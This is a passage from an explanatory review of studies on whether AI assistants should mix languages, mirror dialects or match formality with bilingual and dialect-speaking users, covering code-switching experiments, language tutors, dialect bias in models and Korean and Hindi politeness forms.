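To check their rule, Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean-English bilinguals to choose suitable replies for particular users and questions. Of the 1,948 choices, 1,375 (70.6%) fitted the rule. A reply can be entirely Korean, entirely English, Korean with English words or English with Korean words, and two of these four forms fit the rule for any given user. Random choices from an even spread of the four would therefore fit it about half the time.

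It worked best for users with limited L2 proficiency, where 81.4% of choices fitted. The other two proficiency levels averaged only about 65%, assuming each level had a similar number of choices. This makes sense because people who struggle with a language have a strong practical reason to avoid long explanations in it. People who read both languages easily can understand either one, so they can reasonably differ over whether to follow the question, the topic or their own habits.

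The survey is also biased. All 25 participants had Korean as their first language and English as their second, so they had to guess what would suit the users who were English speakers with some Korean. Jang and colleagues present their model replies as one reasonable standard and accept that users with the same profile may want different things. The evidence favours taking proficiency into account, especially when it is low, but it doesn't establish what a fluent bilingual wants.

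A fixed profile would also miss changes in what one person wants. One of Zhu and Zhao's interviewees sometimes starts a conversation in Portuguese and switches to English when he can express something better in English. Another finds it easier to talk about his culture in his native language. A third sometimes wants a whole conversation translated to check that she has understood it. A fourth is often content with a reply in whatever language she wrote in, and worries more about whether the answer is correct. The researchers conclude that such preferences are hard to predict and that users should be able to adjust the language themselves.

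### When the user is learning the language

Language learners are a clear exception to Jang and colleagues' rule that people with a weaker L2 should get replies in their L1. A Korean speaker with limited English who says "What is *chamyeodo*?" in the middle of an English sentence may want to keep talking in English and need only the word "participation". Switching to Korean would defeat the purpose of practising.

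Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding EFL Learners' Code-Switching and Teachers' Pedagogical Approaches in LLM-Supported Speaking Practice*, followed 20 Korean undergraduates, whose English ranged from below basic to advanced, as they practised speaking English with an AI tutor for six weeks. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and opened each session by telling students that it understood both English and Korean. The researchers asked them to speak mainly English but to use Korean freely when they needed it.

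The students used some Korean in 589 of 4,157 utterances, or 14%. That is several times the rate of mixed messages in Curaçao and Aruba, but the Korean students were speaking aloud, had been explicitly invited to mix Korean and English, and were practising English, which they didn't fully command. About three-quarters of their switches replaced an English expression that they didn't know or couldn't recall. Only 4% were direct requests for the English, so a tutor that helped only when asked directly would miss most of the gaps in a learner's vocabulary.

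Emily had four ways to respond to a Korean expression. It could give the English equivalent, work it into a question ("You mean...?"), ask the learner to explain in English, or ignore the switch. When a learner used the Korean for "interviewer", for example, Emily asked whether they meant "interviewer", and the learner used the English word in the next sentence. Learners used the suggested English in 68% of the cases where their next turn showed how they had taken the suggestion. They rejected it in 14%, and in the rest they neither objected nor used it properly.

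In a survey afterwards, the students agreed most strongly that being able to switch had reduced their anxiety (5.7 out of 7 on average). They also agreed that it made them more willing to talk (5.5) and, less strongly, that it helped them learn (4.8). Several wrote that when they forgot a word, they could carry on without an awkward pause. Some valued the corrections, and two used Korean on purpose to get them. A few, including one of these two, worried about relying on Korean too much. Park and colleagues had no comparison group with an English-only tutor, so the ratings show what the students appreciated, but not whether they learned more.

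Learners also used Korean for reasons other than not knowing an English word. Nearly a quarter of the switches were for Korean food, holidays and other cultural terms. Learners often kept *kimchi jjigae* when Emily offered "kimchi stew", because the translation lost something they wanted to keep. In another case, a learner explained that "species" was *jong* in Korean. Emily took it to mean "bell", which is also *jong*, and the learner had to correct the tutor repeatedly.

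The researchers also asked nine English teachers how they would respond to recordings of the students. The teachers usually supplied the English for a missing word, often by repeating the learner's sentence with it included, since this felt gentler than a correction. They advised against directly correcting cultural terms, such as the names of dishes. A tutor could accept the Korean name and offer an English one as an option, or ask the learner to explain the dish as if to a foreigner. Sometimes the teachers ignored the Korean. When one learner used a Korean phrase to say that something didn't feel real yet, a teacher simply told them not to worry.

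## Do users like an assistant that mixes languages back?

Experiments on this question usually show people a chatbot that mixes languages and one that doesn't, and ask what they think of each. One of the earliest, *User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems* (Bawa, Choudhury and Bali, 2018), found no overall preference because opinions were so divided. The 68 participants, all fluent Hindi-English bilinguals, compared pairs of short conversations between a person and a chatbot. They rated each chatbot's conversational skill and said which one they preferred.

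The conversations were real English chats between one of the researchers and a chatbot called Ruuh. A bilingual speaker rewrote them so that the person, the chatbot, both or neither mixed in Hindi. In one mixed version, the chatbot calls playing the piano "a zen mood *mere liye*" (the Hindi means "for me").

The researchers sorted the participants by their written comments. About 39% noticed the mixing and liked it, 29% noticed it and disliked it, and 32% didn't mention it or expressed no clear feeling. Participants' age, education, native language and where they had lived did not predict their attitude. Bawa and colleagues add that people could feel strongly for or against mixing, whether or not they mixed languages themselves.

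People who disliked mixing gave the chatbot low ratings even when it mixed fluently. Those who liked mixing cared about how well the chatbot did it, and preferred mixing when the person in the conversation mixed too, as accommodation theory would predict. Their sensitivity to fluency and reciprocity is more informative than the unsurprising finding that people who praised mixing in their comments also rated it highly. Some complaints were about how the chatbot mixed, and one participant thought it was "trying too hard to sound natural".

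How the researchers presented the conversations also mattered. In a pilot, the two conversations in each pair were identical except for the mixing, and participants judged the mixing harshly. Bawa and colleagues suspect that people who mix without thinking about it become critical when a test draws their attention to it. In the main study, they therefore paired conversations that also differed in topic and tone, though participants were still judging conversations they had only read.

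### An experiment with live conversations

In 2020, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues had 91 people in India chat with two bots, first one that used only English and then one that mixed Hindi and English (*Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*). Each chat lasted up to 15 minutes or 15 turns. Participants had to be proficient in English but didn't need to be proficient in Hindi. About half were native Hindi speakers, and about a sixth had only basic Hindi.

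Software at the time could not reliably produce a chosen amount of mixing, so three trained linguists did it by hand. One of them translated each user message into English and passed it to Mitsuku, a popular English chatbot, then rewrote Mitsuku's reply with as much Hindi as a program specified.

The program used an "always mix" policy with 46 people and a "nudge" policy with the other 45. Under "always mix", every reply contained both languages whatever the user wrote, and about half the replies were heavily mixed. Under "nudge", the program started in English, added a little Hindi, and used more only if the user also used Hindi.

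### How nudging works

The linguists rated every message for how much Hindi it contained. Bawa and colleagues turned these ratings into a scale that runs from 0 for English to 7 for Hindi. The natural order of the levels is:

| Level | Main language | What the other language adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | English | Nothing |
| 1 | English | A tag or stock phrase, such as *theek hai* ("okay") |
| 2 | English | Single words |
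| 3 | English | A phrase or clause |
| 4 | Hindi | A phrase or clause |
| 5 | Hindi | Single words |
| 6 | Hindi | A tag or stock phrase |
| 7 | Hindi | Nothing |

Everyday borrowings don't count as mixing, so a Hindi sentence that contains *school* can still be at level 7.

The program chooses the level of the bot's next reply based on the levels of the last three messages: the user's latest message (*u*), the bot's last reply (*b*) and the user's previous message (*v*).

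1. The program checks whether the user is lagging behind the bot. This is the case if *u* < *b* − 1 or if *u* + *v* < *b*.
2. If so, the bot backs off. Its next reply is at level *u* − 1, or at 0 if *u* is already 0.
3. If not, the bot nudges. The program averages *u*, *b* and *v*, rounds down and adds a random whole number from 0 to 3. The result can't go above 7.

The researchers adjusted the probabilities of the random numbers after a small pilot, in which they asked users what they thought the bot was doing.

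In one of the study's sample conversations, the participant mixes languages back. After a few messages in English, the participant wrote that they were heading for a movie. All three levels were 0, so the program nudged, and the bot's reply began with *Sacchi?* ("Really?"), a level 1 tag. The participant answered, "Oh you speak Hindi? *Sahi hai!*" ("Great!"), also at level 1. Now *u* and *b* were 1 and *v* was 0, so neither condition for backing off held. The average, two-thirds, rounds down to 0, and a random addition of 2 would give level 2. The bot's next reply fits this, since it thanked the participant for "*aapka* criticism", in which *aapka* ("your") is the one Hindi word. The amount of Hindi increased even though Mitsuku had mistaken a compliment for criticism.

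If the participant had ignored *Sacchi?* and written another message in English, *u* and *v* would both be 0 and *b* would be 1. Since 0 + 0 is less than 1, the bot would back off to level 0 and reply in English.

If the user then wrote in English again, all three levels would be 0 and the bot could nudge again immediately. The program considers only the last three messages, so someone who never writes in Hindi could still get some in every second reply. That may be tolerable for 15 turns, but an assistant that people use every day would need to remember that a user had not responded to earlier nudges.

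Nudging also starts with too little mixing for someone who mixes from the beginning, because the bot's first reply is always in English, even to a message like the Hindi-English one about rescheduling a meeting. If that message and the user's next one were both at level 4, the bot's second reply would be between levels 2 and 5. The method is more useful for finding out whether someone who writes in English would welcome some Hindi.

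### What the participants thought

On a seven-point scale, participants gave the two mixing bots together a higher average rating than the English bot for conversational ability (5.28 vs. 4.46) and human-likeness (5.24 vs. 4.39). Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

In their comments, 53% of participants indicated that the mixing had raised their rating and 13% that it had lowered it. It made no difference to the other 34%. Those who liked it found the bot friendlier or more relatable, and some said they talked that way with friends and family. Those who disliked it complained of informality, awkward sentences or too much mixing.

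Bawa and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that always mixing is a "high risk-high gain" policy and that nudging is safer when an assistant knows little about its user. The 64 participants who mixed languages themselves rated the nudging bot 5.38 for human-likeness and the always-mixing bot 5.5. Ratings of the nudging bot varied slightly less (a standard deviation of 1.07, against 1.20). If about half of the 64 used each bot, the standard error of the difference in average ratings would be about 0.28 points, more than twice the difference. The difference in standard deviations is also small enough to be chance.

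This comparison also leaves out the 27 people who didn't mix languages, the group that nudging is supposed to protect. The nudging bot stayed closer to these users' level of Hindi than the always-mixing bot did, but it was designed to, so this doesn't show that they liked it any better.

Participants who felt the bot matched their own mixing were more likely to call its language natural. Matching may make a bot sound natural, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have answered both questions favourably.

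### Was it the mixing they liked?

The main weakness of the 2020 experiment is that the English bot always came first. By the second conversation, participants had learned what the bot could talk about and how to keep it on track. The researchers chose this order because they thought that people who had already met a bot that knew Hindi would judge an English one unfairly, and that people at the time expected a chatbot to use English. But another group could have talked to the English bot twice, which would have shown how much ratings rise in a second conversation when the language stays the same.

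The experiment also had no Hindi-only bot. Some participants may have been pleased to see any Hindi, and might have liked a bot that wrote entirely in Hindi just as much. The experiment therefore supports mixing over using only English, but it can't show that mixing is better than using only Hindi.

The linguists' work may also have favoured the mixing bots. In the English condition, they mostly relayed Mitsuku's replies, sometimes adding an English tag to make them more conversational. In the mixing conditions, they rewrote the replies, and a person's rewording could make a bot seem more human in any language.

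The researchers made every bot wait at least about 20 seconds before replying, so that mixing languages would not make one slower than another. About 15% of participants complained about the delay. About 20% complained about irrelevant replies, which seem to have mattered more than the language. Seven people found the mixing bot's replies irrelevant but not the English bot's, and they rated the English bot as more human-like (4.85 against 4.28).

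Mixing probably contributed to the higher ratings, since about half the participants credited it. But the difference of about 0.8 points also includes any benefit from practice, novelty and human rewriting.

### Predictable and unpredictable mixing

A more recent Spanish-English experiment avoids the problem of order because each participant used only one version of the bot. For *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025) recruited fluent Spanish speakers living in the United States, most of whom considered English their stronger language. Each participant played four rounds of a map game with a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. One player described a route past landmarks and the other tried to draw it, alternating roles each round.

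The first of two experiments had 218 participants and compared five ways for the bot to choose the language of its replies, most of which were entirely in one language. One version kept the language GPT-4 chose. The others matched the language of the participant's last message, always replied in the other language, changed language after three replies in a row in the same language, or changed the language of a random half of GPT-4's replies.

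Only random switching made a clear difference to people's experience. With it, participants rated their enjoyment at 70.0 out of 100, against 83.6 with the unaltered bot, and found communication harder (43.5 against 29.8). They did not draw significantly worse routes or feel significantly less successful.

The bot that always replied in the other language did not do significantly worse than the unaltered one, although Geckt and colleagues had expected people to find it uncooperative. They suggest that when a participant switched to Spanish and the bot switched to English, the bot's switch might have seemed like a courtesy in return. Its pattern was also easy to predict, unlike the random bot's.

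The bot that matched the participant's language did no better than the unaltered bot either. GPT-4 already tended to follow the participant's language, so the two versions produced similar conversations, mostly in a single language. The result is therefore weak evidence about how mirroring compares with ignoring the user's language.

### What is wrong with "la fork"?

In the second experiment, with 171 participants, the bot wrote in Spanish and replaced some nouns with English ones. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and the word for "the" has to match, as in *el tenedor* ("the fork", masculine) and *la cuchara* ("the spoon", feminine).

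Spanish-English bilinguals who put an English noun into a Spanish sentence often use the masculine *el* whatever the gender of the Spanish word, as in *el fork* and *el spoon*. *La spoon* is also possible because *cuchara* is feminine, but it is less common. *La fork* sounds wrong because *tenedor* is masculine. The researchers built one bot that made this mistake, producing phrases such as *la tiger* and *la tree*.

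| The bot's language | Enjoyment | Difficulty communicating | Self-rated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish only | 86.0 | 37.3 | 69.5 |
| Spanish with *el spoon* | 84.1 | 31.7 | 75.0 |
| Spanish with *el fork* and *la spoon* | 77.9 | 42.3 | 65.1 |
| Spanish with *la fork* | 74.7 | 48.6 | 67.8 |

People who got *la fork* enjoyed the game significantly less than people who got only Spanish, and found communication harder. Their self-rated success was significantly lower only when compared with the *el spoon* group's, and their routes were as accurate as the Spanish-only group's, so Geckt and colleagues' statement that they were less successful needs qualifying.

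The *el spoon* group drew more accurate routes than the Spanish-only group and found the bot's instructions easier to understand. The English nouns may have helped simply because most participants were stronger in English. But the *el spoon* group did not enjoy the game more than the Spanish-only group did.

People enjoyed the bot that wrote *el fork* and *la spoon* significantly less than the Spanish-only bot, even though its articles were grammatically acceptable. It replaced nouns of both genders, so it mixed about twice as often as the other two mixing bots. The amount of mixing may have been the problem, as it was for some participants in India, but this experiment did not vary the amount separately from the grammar.

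### Users copy the bot

Nudging treats a user's language mixing as a sign that they like the bot's mixing. That sign would be unreliable if people copied a bot's mixing whether they liked it or not.

For *What Code-Switching Strategies are Effective in Dialogue Systems?*, Ahn, Jimenez and colleagues collected 587 Spanish-English conversations from 296 people in 2020. Each person had a list of ten friends and chatted with a bot to work out which friend was also on the bot's list. The bot followed fixed rules and kept to one style of mixing throughout. In one style, it inserted Spanish nouns into English sentences ("Do you have any *amigo* who studies *lingüística*?"). In another, it changed language partway through the sentence ("Do you have any friend *que estudie lingüística*?").

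Participants tended to adopt the bot's style, significantly more than when the bot switched languages at random points. They often copied the pattern without copying the words. For example, one bot began its sentences in English and ended them in Spanish. After it used the Spanish word for accounting, a participant wrote "accounting" in English and finished the sentence in Spanish.

Participants mixed languages in about 70% of these conversations. The invitation to the game was titled "Charlemos en Spanglish!" ("Let's chat in Spanglish!"), so this figure doesn't show that most people mix spontaneously with a bot. But everyone got the same invitation, so it can't explain why people with different bots mixed in different ways. Geckt and colleagues also describe a Hindi-English version of the game, in which people mixed significantly more when the bot mixed than when it used one language.

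Participants copied the bot's mixing even though their instructions never mentioned it. Those with the Spanish-only bot put an English noun after a Spanish article 17 times, compared with 110 times for those whose bot used *el spoon*. Participants with the *la fork* bot did so only 58 times, perhaps because its bad mixing put people off. Five people in that group produced phrases like *la fork*, compared with one or two in each of the other groups. Hardly anyone in the *la fork* group wrote phrases like *el spoon*, which are normal among bilinguals but which their bot never used.

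The random bot from the first experiment is the best evidence that users can copy a bot's language mixing without liking it. People who used it changed language in 20.6% of their messages, compared with 6.0% for the unaltered bot, yet they enjoyed the game less. A nudging program would have counted some of those switches as encouragement.

This also makes one of the findings from India harder to interpret. Participants who mixed languages rated the mixing bots as more human-like than other participants did. They may have mixed because they liked the bots, or liked the bots because they could read both languages easily. A program can't determine which from the mixing alone. If it responds with more Hindi when a user copies its Hindi, it may lead the user to a level of mixing they would not have chosen.

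### Choctaw speakers and learners

Two small studies of Choctaw, an endangered Indigenous language of the United States, suggest that the language an assistant mixes in may affect people's responses more than the mixing itself. Brixey and Traum (2026), in *Can code-switching improve the user experience with a dialogue system app*, tested a spoken dialogue app that interviews people about their lives and records them talking in Choctaw. Half of the 28 participants used a version that spoke only English, and half used one that mixed in Choctaw, with questions such as "How did you learn to speak *Chahta*?"

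Overall, the two versions got similar ratings. Participants were equally willing to continue with either one and about equally willing to recommend it. Among first-language Choctaw speakers, however, those who used the mixing version were significantly more likely to feel that it knew Choctaw and belonged to their social group. Second-language speakers showed no such difference.

This result is tentative. By one of the paper's two conflicting counts, only five first-language speakers used the mixing version. The researchers also found significant differences in seven of 65 statistical comparisons, when about three would be expected by chance.

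In the other study, *Does a code-switching dialogue system help users learn conversational fluency in Choctaw?*, Brixey and Traum had eleven learners use a chatbot that told animal stories in Choctaw and another eleven use one that told them in a mixture of Choctaw and English. The mixing chatbot scored significantly higher on a combined measure of engagement and connection. Both groups made small gains on a vocabulary test, with no significant difference between them.

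In both studies, mixing probably added the stronger language of the people who responded well to it. The learners got some English instead of a Choctaw-only conversation, and the first-language speakers got some Choctaw instead of an English-only one. The learners may also have been glad to be understood, since the Choctaw-only chatbot answered most English messages by encouraging them to use Choctaw. Testing a chatbot that used only each person's stronger language would help to separate these explanations, as a Hindi-only bot would have in India.

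### How well do these results apply to today's assistants?

Both Hindi-English experiments and the friend-finding game predate assistants built on large language models. Geckt and colleagues used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and altered its replies with translation software and word lists. The Choctaw systems are recent but used replies people had written in advance, partly because the researchers found language models wrote unreliable Choctaw. None of these experiments tested whether people like the way a current model mixes languages by itself, and none of the later ones repeated the comparison between nudging and always mixing. The 2026 study in Curaçao and Aruba used current models, but the researchers told the chatbot to write each reply in a single language.

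Linguists wrote the mixed replies in the 2020 experiment in India, so its results reflect mixing by fluent bilinguals rather than the limits of the software of the time. They should still apply to a current assistant if it mixes languages equally well. The participants' expectations are more likely to be out of date. Of the 91 participants, 62 had rarely or never used a chatbot, and one that used some Hindi may have pleasantly surprised them.

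The experiments also had people make small talk, play games or tell stories, and nobody asked for medical information or an email to their manager. In 2018 Bawa and colleagues suggested that a person might enjoy mixing in casual conversation but prefer one language for booking a flight or finding a scientific article. Similarly, people who like an assistant to say *yaar* in a chat about films may not want it in an explanation of their test results.

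### Letting users choose

Cihan, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bilingual by default* that voice assistants should always understand mixed language but let users decide whether the assistant mixes languages too. They point out that bilingual people sometimes know a word but can't recall it quickly, especially in their weaker language or when they are tired. If they can say the word in their other language, they don't have to stop and search for it. This helps them whichever language the assistant replies in.

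Cihan and colleagues did not test their proposal on users, but it fits the evidence. A setting would let the 29% of participants in the 2018 study who disliked mixing avoid it, while keeping it available to the 39% who liked it. Bawa and colleagues were wary of relying on what people say they want, because people often mix languages without thinking about it. They preferred to watch how users respond, so they proposed nudging. But people also copy a bot unconsciously, so an assistant that nudges should give more weight to a complaint or a request for one language than to a few borrowed words in a user's replies.

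## Should an assistant copy a user's dialect, slang or level of formality?

A bilingual person may find a mixed reply easier to follow than one in a single language, but copying a user's dialect, slang or level of formality seldom makes a reply easier to understand. Most Americans who write in African American English (AAE) also read standard American English easily, so a reply in AAE mainly changes what the assistant seems to imply about them and about itself. Mirroring is therefore more contested within a language than between languages. Most of the evidence concerns AAE, with some from other varieties of English and from German.

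### Formality, slang and dialect

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test request that mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" and a budget that "been canceled". Standard English would have *keeps* and *has been*. The quoted forms follow the regular grammar of African American English, and neither makes the request casual.

An assistant could copy the tone of such a message by using contractions and short sentences. If the user had called the tickets "mad expensive", it could copy the slang. It could also copy the grammar and write "your sister keep dragging you".

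Contractions don't belong to any particular group, so copying them is unlikely to offend anyone. Slang often marks an age group or a community, and it dates quickly. People mostly learn the grammar of a dialect as children, from family and neighbours, so an assistant that uses it implies a background it doesn't have. Spelling is easy to decide, because someone who writes *colour* will probably want *colour* back, especially if they plan to paste the reply into their own document.

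### How speakers judge an assistant that uses their dialect

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 users of queer slang, which is used in LGBTQ+ communities. All lived in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. An assistant offered help in standard English for one video, and in AAE or queer slang for the other. Participants could accept its help or answer on their own, and the researchers measured reliance by how often they accepted.

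The table gives each significant difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. A *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The results cover the roughly 400 people in each group who recognized the dialect or slang.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang users |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No significant difference |
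| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
| Feeling of connection | No significant difference | Higher with queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference |

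Users' comments were divided. One AAE speaker said the assistant's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said its AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". A queer slang user enjoyed "being called diva", but another said that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". The researchers tagged 32% of the queer slang users' comments as expressing positive emotions about the slang version, compared with about 4% of the AAE speakers' comments about the AAE version. They suggest the difference is partly because people often grow up speaking AAE at home but usually pick up queer slang later in life.

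The experiment doesn't quite test mirroring, because the assistant used AAE in response to questions in standard English. That is closer to over-accommodation. The researchers also withheld the answers from its suggestions, so participants saw only friendly openings and expressions of confidence. This made the style unusually prominent.

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) tested African American English (AAE) in whole chatbot conversations on subjects such as shopping, healthcare and education. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's side in light, medium or heavy AAE, and 12 AAE-speaking students rated the results. The students rated the standard English version best on every measure and heavy AAE generally worst. The heavy versions respelled more than three words per turn to suggest pronunciation, such as *han'* for "hand". Finch and colleagues think these respellings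 made the dialect look exaggerated and offensive.

Eight students also rated spoken versions. They slightly preferred standard English in an African American voice to the same English in a standard American voice. They found the chatbot with the African American voice more similar to themselves and easier to communicate with. The students therefore seem to have welcomed some signs of a shared background, even though written AAE lowered their ratings.

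Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, came closer to testing mirroring, because the messages themselves were in dialect. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 letters, posts and texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Two were standard American and British English, and the other eight included AAE and Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. Other native speakers rated the replies.

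When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, raters of the eight non-standard varieties found its replies 10% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding the message. Warmth and friendliness didn't change significantly, though one might expect imitation to improve them. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better understanding, but raters found them 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. The increase was 39% for the two standard varieties and 14% for the others. Telling a model to match someone's style may therefore lead it to exaggerate that style, whichever variety the person uses. Both models are now several generations old.

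More recent evidence suggests that people want an assistant to be less colloquial than they are, even when it uses their dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared pairs of replies in their own dialect, one worded as a user might write it and the other as an assistant might. Speakers preferred the assistant-style reply in 53% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the dialect. Because both replies were in dialect, these comparisons don't show whether speakers would have preferred standard English to either.

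People's preferences also depend on the task. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted from assistants, a customer-service bot, a teaching avatar, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. Participants could choose standard English, African American English (AAE), automatic matching or a switch they controlled, or say they had no preference. Most wanted standard English or the switch. Automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages, while standard English was the favourite for email.

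Autocomplete differs from the other cases because the user sends the words as their own. If it rewrites a text to a cousin in standard English, the cousin may wonder why the user suddenly sounds stiff. For the same reason, an assistant has a stronger case for using a person's dialect when drafting a message for them than when talking to them.

### Being understood without switching

People who want to use their dialect with an assistant don't necessarily want the assistant to use it too. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) studied 30 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit. Participants kept diaries of health questions they might ask, then asked a Google Home speaker questions. Several felt that it understood only standard English. "You do have to change your words," said one, who also mentioned changing diction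 and avoiding "exotic" names. Some gave up on a question when the speaker didn't understand, and many blamed their own lack of technical skill.

The study had no comparison group, and about half the participants had never used such a device. Some of their problems, such as forgetting to say "Hey Google" or being cut off mid-question, could happen to anyone. But dialect and accent probably contributed. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which commercial speech recognition had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

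Like the students in Curaçao and Aruba who wrote to a chatbot in English, people who change their English for a machine may not be writing as they would prefer. An assistant can spare them this effort by understanding their dialect and not correcting it unless they ask, even if it replies in standard English.

### What models infer from a dialect

An assistant that replies to everyone in standard English can still treat some users worse than others. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told to imitate the user's dialect, its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of standard American English but only 3% of those of African American English. Raters in Fleisig and colleagues' study still found its replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standard ones. Part of this gap may have causes other than dialect,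 since the messages came from different sources and a different group of people rated each variety.

Matched-guise probing avoids this problem by keeping the meaning of a text the same and changing only the dialect. It resembles the 1973 experiment in which one French Canadian recorded his description of a picture in four ways. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used this method to show that language models associated writers of AAE with more negative traits. The dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal convictions. The researchers called this prejudice covert because the texts didn't mention race. Neither increasing the models' size nor training them on human feedback removed it.

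Later models show a similar bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-era model from OpenAI. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, one in AAE and one in standard English, on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When rating each tweet separately, they rated the AAE versions worse, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they were shown both versions together, the gap usually grew, by an average of about 52% for DeepSeek-V3. The first result is more relevant to an assistant answering one person, and the second to a system that ranks job applicants. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

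In Germany, more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on seven of these dialects, including Bavarian. Every model linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions. Describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model a text written in dialect. A setting in which users name their dialect could therefore lead an assistant to treat them worse.

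Chatbots in 2026 still rarely reply in African American English (AAE) by default. Kou and colleagues sent five deployed chatbots the same requests in several varieties and in standard English. They scored how much the replies followed the user's variety, excluding phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies differ between varieties as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all.

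| What the user's message contained | Scores of the five chatbots |
|---|---|
| AAE grammar | At most 0.009 |
| Informal standard English | At most 0.053 |
| British spelling | 0.089 to 0.207 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.116 to 0.502 |

Prestige alone can't explain these scores, because Nigerian Pidgin has much less prestige than British English. Many linguists class Pidgin as a separate language, and the chatbots may be treating it more like one. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the low score for AAE either. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to reply in the user's variety, it produced AAE features at about 57% of the rate found in authentic text.

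A model can produce these features and still use the dialect badly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used too little AAE grammar and presented stereotypes about Black people's upbringing in a very positive tone. Finch and colleagues tried to keep such content out by having the model change only the dialect of a finished reply. An assistant could do the same when a user asks for AAE, although the original reply could still be condescending.

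### Respect or appropriation?

The argument for copying a dialect is that always answering in standard English may reinforce what linguists call standard-language ideology, the belief that one variety is correct and the others are mistakes. It may also put pressure on people to write the same way. By answering a question about a tax form in African American English, an assistant would treat the dialect as suitable for serious business. This might also put some people at ease, as it did the participant who felt the assistant talked like them.

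This argument also casts doubt on the user studies. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study thought the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". If stigma is part of the reason people prefer standard English, an assistant that follows their preference helps sustain the stigma. But a developer who overrode that preference to improve people's attitudes to their own dialect would be patronizing them.

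One argument against copying draws on the anthropologist Jane Hill's work on "Mock Spanish", joking phrases such as *no problemo* and *el cheapo* that White Americans use in English, usually to seem funny and easy-going. Hill argued that the jokes depend on demeaning images of Spanish speakers and repeat them even when the speaker means no harm. An assistant that added a little African American English to a reply to seem relaxed would be using the dialect in much the same way.

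The sociolinguist Ben Rampton studied teenagers in a multi-ethnic part of the English Midlands who used Panjabi, Caribbean Creole or exaggerated Asian English without belonging to the group associated with it. This "crossing" could express friendship or admiration as well as mockery. But it tended to happen in games, jokes and other moments when the usual rules were relaxed, and speakers had to consider who was listening. Whether it was acceptable depended on relationships that an assistant doesn't have.

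A central question is whether people object to any imitation of their dialect or only to bad imitation, which better models should fix. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge passages in which a model or a real person continued someone's interview or post. On average, they didn't find the models' African American English mocking or offensive, except that they slightly agreed that Llama 3's continuations of posts were mocking. Some individual passages were very bad, such as one in which Mixtral wrote "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up".

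These annotators were judging continuations of a speaker's own story, not a chatbot's attempt to befriend them. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study disliked the idea of AI using AAE at all, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black", and more accurate grammar wouldn't address that objection.

When a user directly asks for African American English (AAE), the assistant is no longer presuming anything about them, which largely removes the objection to using it, at least for that user. This is a good reason to use AAE when users ask for it and otherwise to reply in relaxed standard English. Kou and colleagues likewise think a dialect's speakers should decide whether and when a model uses it.

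### Polite forms that don't go both ways

An assistant that copies a user's dialect risks claiming too much closeness. Copying the user's level of formality can cause the same problem in languages that build politeness into their grammar. In 1960, the psychologist Roger Brown and Albert Gilman, a professor of English, described how pronouns such as French *tu* and *vous* express both closeness and power. Equals usually use the same form with each other, but a more powerful person may use the familiar form and get the polite one back.

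Korean speakers show politeness partly through verb endings. An older person may use casual endings with a younger one who replies politely, and neither finds this odd. A user might type *igeo yoyakhae jwo*, a casual way to say "summarize this". A natural reply is *yoyakhae deurilgeyo* ("I'll summarize it for you"), which has a polite ending and a humble verb for doing something for someone. An assistant that copied the user's level would write *yoyakhae julge*, as a friend might. A 60-year-old user who thinks of the assistant as a service could find that rude.

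In Hindi, an older relative may call a younger one by the familiar *tum* and expect the polite *aap* in return. A user who addresses the assistant as *tum* may also expect *aap* back, and the assistant usually doesn't know how old the user is. *Aap* is the safer choice until the user asks for something else, because an unwelcome *tum* can be insulting, while an unnecessary *aap* may seem a little distant.

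Using *aap* doesn't make the rest of the reply formal. The user who wrote "Got the job yaar!!" and asked what to do first could get this answer:

> Wah, congratulations! Aap pehle offer letter dhyan se padhiye.

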